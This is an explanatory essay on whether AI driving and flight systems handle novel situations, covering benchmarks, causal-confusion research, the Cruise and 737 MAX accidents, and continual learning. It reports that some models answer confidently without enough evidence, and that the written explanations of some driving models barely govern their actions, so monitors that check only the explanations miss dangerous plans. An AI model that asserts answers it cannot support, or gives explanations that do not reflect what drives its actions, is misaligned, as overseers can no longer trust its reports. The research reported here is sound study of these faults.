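A newer driving test directly measures whether models decline to answer when they lack the necessary evidence. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) asked each question twice, once with enough images to answer it and once without some essential view, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving. The best of five open models, Google's Gemma 4 12B, answered 67.3% of questions correctly when it had the evidence. When it did not,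 it still gave an answer 30.4% of the time, and the worst model did so 70.6% of the time. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 83% of cases with the full evidence, but in only about 1% of pairs did it both answer correctly with the evidence and decline without it.

Training nearly removed this fault. After the researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on similar pairs, both answered without sufficient evidence less than 2% of the time, and their accuracy with full evidence rose above 80%. The fault is therefore not inherent in this kind of model. However, the training and test questions came from the same collection of driving scenes and had the same kinds of gap in the evidence. A model that has learned to decline when an earlier frame is missing may still be overconfident when the gap is of a kind it was not trained on.

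### Recognising a hazard and braking for it

Some developers have connected such models to the controls. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces a planned path, often with written reasoning. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models and two driving models built on video generators. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, exactly where the driven car had gone next, and compared each model's plan with and without the obstacle. If the driven car continued, it would reach the obstacle in half a second to two seconds.

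Four of the six models barely reacted when a pedestrian was made visible, with their share of safe plans rising by about two percentage points at most. Even in the best result, from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of plans were unsafe. Excluding cases where braking could not have prevented a collision hardly changed the results.

The two Alpamayo models produce written reasoning, but it had too little effect on the driving. For most of the inserted pedestrians, the reasoning mentioned the person and included the correct conclusion that the car should slow down or stop, yet the planned path did not slow the car enough. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both models' planned paths still led to collisions in most scenes.

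The driving model ReCogDrive got worse at coping with the unexpected during ordinary training. Across versions released from three stages of training, its score for normal driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but its safety improvement in low-speed tests where a stationary car appeared fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3. The versions differed in other ways too, so the extra training may not explain the whole decline.

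Theodoridis and colleagues trained ReCogDrive on edited scenes for just 276 steps, changing only the part that produces the path. The benefit of seeing the obstacle rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, with almost no loss in normal driving. The model also braked for animals, which were not in this training. To check that it was not just reacting to signs of editing, the researchers used 308 unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and told the model that its own car was approaching too fast. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

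Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that strange situations are endless but call for only a few responses. A car that can brake hard or steer round an obstacle has most of what it needs to deal with a melon, a moose or a mattress on the road. This makes rare situations look far more manageable for cars. It helps less with aircraft, because the crew of Qantas Flight 32 had no single manoeuvre to fall back on. For driving on roads, 54% is still far too low, although the half-second cases leave any driver little room to respond.

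### New puzzles, and knowing when to stop guessing

General-purpose models have become much better at unfamiliar problems. In *Common Sense Is All You Need*, Latapie (2025) predicted that AI would level off before reaching full autonomy unless developers built in common sense, which he defined partly as the ability to learn a new task from minimal prior knowledge. One of his examples was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that people find easy.

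The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the AI in small game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

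That is hard to reconcile with a plateau, and it undermines any general claim that neural networks cannot handle novelty. Latapie's demand for minimal prior knowledge is also stricter than any driving test, since a learner driver has at least 16 years' experience of how people and objects move. But the puzzles are an easier setting than a road, because nothing changes until the player moves, there is no sensor noise, and a player can learn from a wrong move without hurting anybody.

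A vehicle also has to recognise when it does not know what to do, and the leading models differ widely in this ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the factual questions it failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

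So the model with a perfect score on new puzzles guessed on most of the questions it could not answer. Suppose these rates carried over to driving, which is far from certain, and a car met ten scenes it could not interpret correctly. At the 59% rate, it would act on a wrong interpretation in about six. At the 4% rate, it would usually stop and request help in all ten. For a car that can stop safely, the second model might be the better driver even if it interpreted fewer scenes correctly.

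### From the data centre to a moving car

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) put general-purpose models in control of a real Toyota Corolla. The models received camera images and chose the steering and speed on a 127-metre course marked with cones in a parking lot. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts and could reflect on its mistakes between them.

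| Model | Furthest progress | Typical delay before a driving command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100%, on the second attempt | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 11% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 5.4 s |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finish in under five minutes, which is remarkable for a model with probably no special training in driving, although a teenager would need less than one minute. Each model had only one series of attempts, and the car's wide turning circle made errors hard to correct, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the ranking.

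The delays alone would rule these models out as drivers in traffic. At 50 km/h a car covers 68 metres in 4.9 seconds and more than 300 metres in 22.2 seconds. Even at the very low speeds of the test, the Corolla typically moved about 4 metres between the image Astra was using and the start of its next command. Some of this delay arose because the laptop running the agents was connected through a phone. A smaller model on board, like Waymo's student, would respond faster but might lose some of the rare knowledge.

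The models also could not reliably work out where things in the image were on the ground. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first corner, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. GPT-5.6 Sol used the colour of the cones to decide the side. It later identified this as a mistake and planned to ignore colour, but failed in the same place again. The Alpamayo models also had trouble turning a correct description into correct driving.

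Vehicles also need a level of reliability that none of these tests measures. Suppose that one mile in 3,000 contains a rare scene, as in Waymo's logs, and that a car handles 99% of them correctly. It would mishandle one about every 300,000 miles. Most of those errors would do no harm, but a large fleet would make several every day.

### Writing common sense down

Some researchers prefer to supply common sense as explicit rules. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* describes a trial of this approach in a driving simulator. One rule is that if other vehicles are crossing the junction in front of the car, the car's traffic light must be red, even if the camera suggests otherwise. Human drivers reason like this when low sun hides a signal.

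| What the system had to identify | Vision network alone | Network with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, 100 other road users | 47.9% | 95.5% |
| Traffic lights, 200 other road users | 76.3% | 83.9% |
| Blocked lane, first recording | 49.4% | 100% |
| Blocked lane, second recording | 93.0% | 100% |

The gains are large, partly because the network was weak. Its training data lacked the bad weather in the traffic-light recordings. Those recordings also lasted only about 30 seconds to a couple of minutes, and the rules help only when the behaviour of other vehicles gives a clue. The rules would mislead the car if the crossing vehicle were an ambulance running a red light, and they would be little use in a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025, when the signals were dark. Whoever writes the rules would need to add an exception for each case.

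The same approach has been easier to apply to simulated drones. In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) used a logic program that can make default assumptions and withdraw them when evidence contradicts them. Their drone completed five tasks, such as delivering a package and spraying garden beds, and it correctly skipped a bed blocked by rubble. The program can print the chain of rules behind each action, which no neural network can do as dependably. Each round of reasoning took about a second, and the simulator identified every object, so the drone never had to interpret an image.

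Kimbrell and colleagues describe the drone's decisions as guaranteed to be correct, but the guarantee holds only if the rules and facts it relies on are correct. One of their own examples, as printed, defines a place as unsafe if it is on fire and in a no-fly zone. A program following this definition would not classify a fire outside a no-fly zone as unsafe. A human reader would understand what the rule was meant to say, but the program can only apply it as written. Rules are valuable as a check on a learned system, especially for things that engineers can state precisely, but the people who write them still need common sense.

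### A test that would settle the matter

A decisive test would have to prevent the developer from preparing for it and score what the vehicle does. The developer would first freeze the software. People with no connection to the company would then invent several hundred scenes within the vehicle's operational design domain and keep them secret. For example, two people might carry a large mirror across the street, so that the car's cameras show its own reflection as another car coming straight at it. Ordinary licensed drivers would try every scene on a closed track or in a good simulator, and the examiners would keep only the scenes that nearly all the drivers handled safely.

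Each scene would also need a harmless version. If the mirror is leaning against a wall beside the road, the car should drive on, and a car that stops for every mirror should lose marks. The vehicle would have to respond in real time without remote help. Stopping would count as a pass only where a sensible driver might also stop. The examiners would use each scene only once, because the developer could train on it afterwards.

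The examiners would need more scenes to confirm a lower failure rate. If a car got through 300 independent scenes without a dangerous error, they could be 95% confident that its true failure rate on such scenes was below about 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenes without a dangerous error.

For aircraft, experienced instructors would invent combinations of failures that no checklist covers, and airline crews and the software would face the same combinations in a simulator. The software would have to work from the raw instrument readings, including false ones. It would not have to be perfect, because some of the crews would crash too.

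If a system handled scenes like these as well as competent people do, whether it really had common sense would matter little in practice. If it often misunderstood them but reliably stopped in a safe place, it would be good enough for many cars but very few aircraft. If it confidently acted on its misunderstandings, the critics would be right that a human should stay in charge.

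## Whether AI can tell causes from coincidences

A driving network learns largely from recordings, which show what happens together. When a driver brakes, there is usually a hazard ahead, and many dashboards also show a lit brake light. A network that responds to the light instead of the hazard can do very well on the recordings and still fail on the road.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

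The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Suppose it rains during 10% of car trips, drivers use their wipers on exactly those trips, and cars skid on 2% of wet trips and 0.1% of dry ones.

Seeing means using one fact to estimate how likely another is. If a car has its wipers on, it is probably raining, so the chance that the car will skid is 2%. Statisticians write this chance as P(skid | wipers on).

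Doing is about what an action would change. If an engineer rewires every car so that the wipers always run, the wipers stop being a sign of rain, and the chance of a skid is

P(skid | do(wipers on)) = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%

which is the same as before the rewiring. The "do" means that somebody set the wipers from outside instead of merely observing them.

Imagining otherwise means asking how a single past event would have turned out under different conditions. For example, if a car skidded in the rain, would it have skidded on a dry road? We can't tell from the percentages, because the answer depends on that particular car. If its tyres were bald, it might have skidded anyway.

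Recordings can show that cars skid more often when their wipers are on, but they usually can't show by themselves whether turning on the wipers causes skids. The records would look the same whether rain led to both or wipers made roads slippery. To rule out the second explanation, a system needs either an experiment or prior knowledge of how wipers and roads work.

### The light on the dashboard

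In imitation learning, a network learns to copy what a human did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks trained on the same drives. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though braking causes the light. This is causal confusion, in which a learned policy relies on a signal that accompanies the right action but is not a reason to take it.

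An invented example shows why the usual accuracy test does not detect the problem. In a recording of 10,000 frames, taken at ten per second, the driver brakes 100 times for one second each. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. One network brakes whenever the light is on. Another responds to the road, but starts braking two frames late and stops one frame late.

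| | Network that copies the light | Network that watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames each time the driver brakes | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy on the recording | 98% | 97% |
| Hazards it brakes for when it drives | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100, each 0.2 seconds late |

The network that brakes when the light is on scores higher because the human in the recording turns the light on by braking. When the network drives, nobody presses the brake pedal first, so the light stays off and the car never brakes.

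De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous move as a small number on the screen. A network given the number predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, but it played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than a network without it, but drove only about half as far, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

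The researchers trained a network that could work with any combination of its inputs hidden. To find out which inputs the network should ignore, they either let different versions control the game or asked an expert about the situations in which the versions disagreed most. Both methods add evidence about the effects of actions to what the network's designers can learn from observation.

Reinforcement learning in a simulator, which Waymo uses to train its driving model, provides similar evidence, because a car that never brakes will crash and score badly. Causal confusion is therefore a much greater danger for a network that has only imitated people. But practice exposes a confusion only if the simulator includes a situation in which the misleading signal and the true cause do not occur together. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem "a standing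 hazard of imitation learning". In one common form, a driving network learns that stopped cars stay stopped, so it may fail to pull away. The paper notes that each form has so far needed its own fix, unless developers pay an expert to keep correcting the network while it acts.

### Removing irrelevant traffic

A more direct test for false causes is to remove something that should not matter. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) did this in *CausalAgents*, using networks that predict where a self-driving car will go next. Five people reviewed each recorded scene and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that affected the self-driving car's behaviour. The researchers kept every road user marked by at least one reviewer, on average 13% of those in a scene, and deleted the rest.

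The deletions changed the networks' prediction errors by an average of 25% to 38%, or 7 to 23 centimetres. In most scenes the error barely changed, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one example, the network no longer predicted the right turn that the car made.

One network's prediction improved in about 43% of scenes after the deletions, so the irrelevant traffic had sometimes made its predictions worse. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that networks may learn accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. They also found cases where a network seemed to infer the road's location from other vehicles, although it had a detailed map.

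The predictions may have changed partly because the edited scenes were so empty. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, predictions changed much less. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) also objects that reviewers judged road users individually but the test removed them in groups, and a group can matter even if no single member does. For example, if the self-driving car was behind a queue of five cars, the instructions told reviewers to mark only the nearest one. Deleting the other four removes a good reason to expect the nearest car to brake, so the network should change its prediction.

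Training also reduced the weakness. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly removed stationary road users from one network's training scenes, the network became about a fifth less sensitive to the deletions, and its ordinary predictions became more accurate. More training data also helped. These results are encouraging for developers who expect networks to learn causes from data, although the rare large errors matter most for safety.

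### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent later reviewed the crash for Cruise and found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

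The robotaxi slowed slightly just before it hit her. According to Carrier Management (2024), she then fell mostly out of view of the lidar, though her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera, and the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision. Its procedure after a side collision was to pull over to the kerb, so the car drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. A location error also prevented the software from detecting that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

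Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision because it gets the car out of traffic. The software chose a bad action because it had misidentified the cause of the impact. Almost any driver would have reasoned that a person who was directly in front before the bump and could no longer be seen was probably under the car. A driver who was unsure would have got out to look.

Cruise could prevent a repeat without giving the car that reasoning. The following month, it recalled its 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. A rule never to move after hitting a pedestrian works even when the software has no information about where the pedestrian is. But the car must still detect that it has hit a pedestrian, and engineers thought of the rule only after someone had been badly hurt.

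### When instruments disagree

An aircraft can't stop in flight to diagnose a problem, and two very different causes can produce the same instrument reading. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when software accounts for only one of them.

Boeing added a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was too high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A false reading triggered MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

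MCAS was conventional software, and it followed its instructions. Its designers had in effect assumed that only a high nose could cause a high reading, when a broken sensor could cause one too. The other instruments held enough information to tell the difference. With the wings level in fairly still air,

angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − climb angle

If an aircraft's nose is 8 degrees up and it is climbing at 5 degrees, its angle of attack is about 3 degrees. If the angle-of-attack sensor reads 24 degrees, either that sensor or several other instruments are wrong.

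The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain compared the instruments and concluded that those on the left were wrong. When the aircraft kept trimming its nose down, he switched off the electric trim. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return, and left it off for the rest of the flight. Through this small experiment, at Pearl's level of doing, he learned which system to disable, although the crew didn't know that MCAS existed.

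Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It doesn't have to determine which sensor is faulty, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. When an aircraft needs the sensor data, designers usually fit three sensors and have the computers reject one that disagrees with the other two. But in November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position. The computers used their readings and rejected the correct one, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

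Voting fails in such cases because it counts matching readings regardless of why they match. A good diagnostician asks whether one cause could explain several symptoms, as on Qantas Flight 32, where a single burst engine caused all 53 fault messages. Engineers can program many such links, and a network could learn them by practising on simulated failures. Neither method guarantees a correct diagnosis of a failure that nobody has modelled.

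### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Some critics think that AI can't cope with new conditions unless developers build causal models into it. The theorem supports their view that AI needs causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that developers have to build that knowledge in.

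The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The environment consists of variables that affect one another, such as frost and ice.
- The agent makes a decision that does not alter the variables that determine how good the result will be.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent chooses well after any of a very large set of changes, which includes setting any variable to a fixed value and mixing such changes at random. It may know which change has occurred.

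The proof recovers the causal model from changes in the agent's decisions. Suppose a dispatcher's software chooses between a short mountain road and a long valley road. The mountain road scores +1 without ice and −3 with ice, and the valley road always scores 0. An examiner wants to know p, the probability that frost will produce ice on the mountain road.

The examiner tells the software that there is a probability q that frost has been imposed on the mountain, and otherwise somebody has cleared all the ice. The expected score for the mountain road is then

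q(1 − 4p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 4pq

When q is small, good software chooses the mountain road. The examiner raises q until the software switches to the valley road. At that point the two roads are equally good, so 1 − 4pq = 0 and p = 1/(4q). If the switch comes at q = 0.625, p is 0.4. The same method gives the probability of ice when there is no frost. If the two probabilities differ, frost affects ice. By continuing this way, the examiner can reconstruct the whole network of causes that affect the score.

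The software never had to output these probabilities, but it could not have switched roads at the right points without information equivalent to them. The reconstruction is exact if the software always makes the best possible choice, but if its choices are slightly worse, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may omit weak causal links.

The theorem therefore undermines the claim that a neural network can't contain causal knowledge because nobody put it there. But it doesn't show that any particular network has such knowledge. A car that drives well in ordinary traffic has not adapted to every possible change, and it can't be tested on all of them. Richens and Everitt also note that a network can't learn a causal model from data that are insufficient to identify it. Driving breaks one of their assumptions too, because braking changes what the car behind does. They expected the result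 to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends it.

The theorem also implies that a vehicle without a good causal model of its surroundings would respond badly to at least one change. It doesn't identify that change or show whether the vehicle is ever likely to encounter it.

### Teaching a car to give reasons

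NVIDIA has tried to teach a driving model about causes explicitly. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes a short explanation of its action, such as moving slightly right to avoid construction barriers, and then produces a path for the next six seconds.

A person who has watched a whole video may attribute a driver's braking to something that happened afterwards. To keep this error out of the training explanations, NVIDIA picked a moment about half a second before the driver reacted. Annotators first listed possible causes using only the two seconds of video before that moment. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed set of options, and wrote an explanation using only the causes they had already listed.

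The full dataset has 700,000 video segments. People were to check about 10% of the explanations, while models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the rest. GPT-5 also graded the explanations, and its grades matched human judgements 92% of the time. The explanations therefore mostly record what another AI model identified as the likely cause, and nobody tested them by rerunning the scene without the cone or the cyclist.

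NVIDIA compared the model with a version trained to produce paths without explanations. On difficult recorded scenes, the model's path error was 0.868 metres, about 13% lower than the other version's 0.994 metres. When each version controlled the car in 75 simulated scenarios, the model left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the other version. The model had close encounters with other road users in 3% of scenarios, compared with 4%, a difference of about one scenario, which is well within the margin of error.

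Explanations apparently help the model learn, but a better explanation does not ensure better driving. When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward only good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between the explanation and the path fell from 62% to 53%. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement, it rose to 85%.

A match between a driving model's written explanation and its planned path is only a correlation, and doesn't show that the explanation influenced the path. Both may depend on the same images, just as wiper use and skidding both depend on rain. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how this can happen in Alpamayo. The part that generates the path receives both the written explanation and the model's internal representation of the images, so information can reach the path without passing through the explanation.

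### Changing the written reason

To find out whether the explanation affects the path, researchers must change the explanation and nothing else. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which the car should turn right if someone rewrites the explanation to call for a right turn, even if the images call for staying in lane.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers reversed the decision in each model's explanation of its driving, replaced it with one from another scene, or deleted it. They also reworded each explanation without changing its meaning, because a model may react to any change of wording. Changing the meaning altered the vehicle's path much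 less than blanking out the camera images did. The researchers also erased objects that the models had given as reasons, such as a stopped truck, and reran the models. They concluded that the explanations were only weakly connected to the driving.

Other evidence is mixed. In the ReactBench-AD tests, the Alpamayo models often failed to stop in time when told to. However, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning did affect its actions when it was tested in a driving simulator on a separate benchmark, VLADriveBench. Both results can be right, since the reasoning may affect actions much less than the images do. It may also affect some decisions more than others.

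A weak connection between the explanation and the path can be safer when the explanation is wrong. If the explanation describes the road as clear but the images show a pedestrian, it is better for the path to follow the images and avoid the pedestrian. But the weak connection also means that engineers can't rely on the explanation to learn why the car acted. After a crash, the explanation might contain a plausible cause that had little influence on the path, and a monitor that checked only the explanations would miss some dangerous plans.

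### Causal questions about real streets

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests causal reasoning at all three of Pearl's levels with 7,285 questions about recorded scenes in Boston and Singapore. It divides what the cameras could see into three groups. A green light is active if the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because they don't affect the car yet but would if they stepped out. A car parked well out of the way is a distractor.

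The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models of similar size. They also measured how far each model's planned path was from the recorded car's path.

| Model | Causal questions answered correctly | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general-purpose) | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m |
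| Random guessing | 45.8% | |

Across all 13 models, how well a model answered causal questions was almost unrelated to how well it planned a path. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error but ranked only seventh on the questions. A network can drive well in recorded scenes without being able to answer questions about them, but its paths should at least change correctly when the scene does. When Chembu and colleagues asked for the path the car would take if, for example, the light were red, most models either hardly changed their plan or changed it far too much.

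Alpamayo 1.5 did worse than guessing, and almost 34 points worse than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model the researchers paired it with. Its score may be low partly because answers that the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. Another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only about 2 points below its general-purpose counterpart, so learning to drive need not damage a model's causal reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to what the training rewarded.

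The researchers tested only models small enough to be plausible candidates for use in a car. The evidence on larger models comes from building the test, when the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from Anthropic, draft a diagram of causes for each scene. People checked the 3,189 diagrams and had to correct 46% of them. Most of the corrections changed whether something was marked as a cause, and the most common error was treating an irrelevant object as a cause. The researchers note that their instructions to the model may have been partly responsible.

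Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since then. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles suggests that the best models can now learn causes well by experiment. Learning this way is closer to what the Lion Air captain did than to answering questions about a photograph, but a vehicle can try only safe experiments.

### Changing one thing at a time

A convincing test would combine these methods and score what the vehicle does. Examiners would start with several hundred scenes that the vehicle handles correctly and make two versions of each, one without the true reason for the vehicle's action and one without something that merely accompanied it. For example, a car that stops for a child beside an ice-cream van should drive on when the child is removed and the road is clear, but still stop when only the van is removed.

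Examiners should score the car separately on scenes where they removed something irrelevant and scenes where they removed a cause. A car could get a perfect score on the first kind by ignoring every change, or on the second by reacting to every change. Examiners should therefore compare the lower score with that of good human drivers. Some scenes should also break patterns common in the training data, for instance by having a police officer wave all the other cars through a red light.

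For aircraft, examiners would give the software identical readings with different causes, such as a real loss of airspeed and an iced-up probe. The software could compare other instruments or make small, safe control movements before deciding. Some failures would have to affect several sensors at once, so that a majority vote among them gave the wrong answer. The examiners would compare how often the software and airline crews found the cause in time, and how often they made a recoverable situation worse while still unsure.

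## Whether a vehicle must keep learning in service

The model in a robotaxi is frozen, so it learns nothing after its last training run. Cities put up new signs and allow new kinds of vehicle, and ice or damage can change how a craft responds within seconds. Critics often cite the lack of continual learning as a basic difference between AI and a human driver or pilot. A vehicle can benefit from new experience in several ways, and only one of them requires its model's parameters to change while it is moving.

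| | What changes | How quickly | Which vehicles benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting within a trip | Estimates and stored observations, while the parameters stay fixed | Seconds | One, usually until the trip ends |
| Fleet retraining | The parameters, in a new version that engineers test before release | Weeks or months | All of them |
| Learning in operation | The parameters, while the vehicle drives or flies | Seconds to days | One, unless vehicles share what they learn |

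A car adapts within a trip if it detects its wheels slipping, lowers its estimate of the road's grip and starts braking earlier. The line between this and learning in operation is not sharp, because both change numbers inside the software. But engineers decided in advance what the grip estimate means and how it affects the brakes, so they can test its whole range before release. A parameter in a large neural network has no such fixed meaning, and changing it may affect behaviour unrelated to grip.

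### Forgetting the old task

Catastrophic forgetting is the best-known obstacle to learning in operation. A network with only two parameters is enough to show it. Suppose the network decides how hard a car brakes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully):

braking = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if there is something in the road ahead, and x₂ is 1 if it looks like steam. Task A is to brake fully for pedestrians, and training on them gives θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. In service, the car meets steam rising from a manhole and brakes fully for that too. Task B is to ignore steam. If the car trains on steam alone, its error depends only on the sum θ₁ + θ₂, so training lowers both parameters equally until the sum is zero.

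| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Braking for a pedestrian | Braking for steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After training on steam alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A solution to both tasks | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The car now ignores steam, but it brakes only half as hard for pedestrians, even though the new training included no pedestrians. Both tasks use θ₁, and none of the steam examples penalized changing it.

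In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where

- L_B is the error on task B
- θ*ᵢ is the value of parameter i after task A
- Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how much a small change in that parameter would have altered the network's answers on task A
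- λ sets how strongly training protects the old task.

The penalty pulls each parameter back towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for the parameters that mattered most. In the braking example, F₁ is 1, and F₂ is 0 because nothing in task A looked like steam. The penalty therefore resists changes to θ₁ but not to θ₂, so training ends at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, which solves both tasks.

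Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train one network on ten Atari games. The network learned to play several of them well, whereas ordinary training kept erasing what had been learned from earlier games, but it did not match ten separate networks. In a real network, most parameters matter a little to many tasks, so the penalty protects old skills partly by making new ones harder to learn. Fᵢ is also accurate only near the old parameter values.

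A simpler remedy, called replay, is to mix old examples with the new ones. A car that trained on pedestrians and steam together would also reach 1 and −1. Replay is easy in a data centre, where the developer keeps the old recordings and can repeat the old tests. A car would have to carry a good sample of its training data and the computing power to train on it. Forgetting is therefore a much more serious problem for learning in operation than for fleet retraining.

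### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of image. In one set-up, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model, although the later tasks were no harder. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to their inputs, and others had become duplicates of one another.

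They found the same decline in a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep walking as the floor's friction changed, a situation closer to a vehicle's. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random values during training. Networks trained this way kept learning across thousands of tasks.

These networks were small and started without pretraining, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast a large driving model would decline. The danger for a vehicle is that the decline is gradual. A car that had learned in operation for years might drive familiar streets as well as ever but take far longer than it once did to adjust to a new kind of scooter. Developers can avoid most of this decline by retraining from scratch or from an earlier saved version.

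### Remembering without changing the parameters

General-purpose AI models are frozen in use too. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten mental abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Newer models learn far better within a session. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But a frozen model that has mastered a game will start its next session without that knowledge unless somebody has saved a record of it.

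Developers have three main ways round this:

- **Long context.** The model receives a long record of what has happened so far along with each new question.
- **Memory tools.** The model writes notes to a file and searches them later.
- **Test-time training.** The software briefly trains a copy of the model on the problem at hand, often discarding the changes afterwards.

A long context can hold a lot of text but only a little video. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens (the units into which it divides its input) and uses 250 for each image. A car with eight cameras taking ten images a second would fill that context in 50 seconds. Driving models compress their inputs far more than this, but a car still can't keep every past trip in raw form. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts as a way to compensate for the missing memory.

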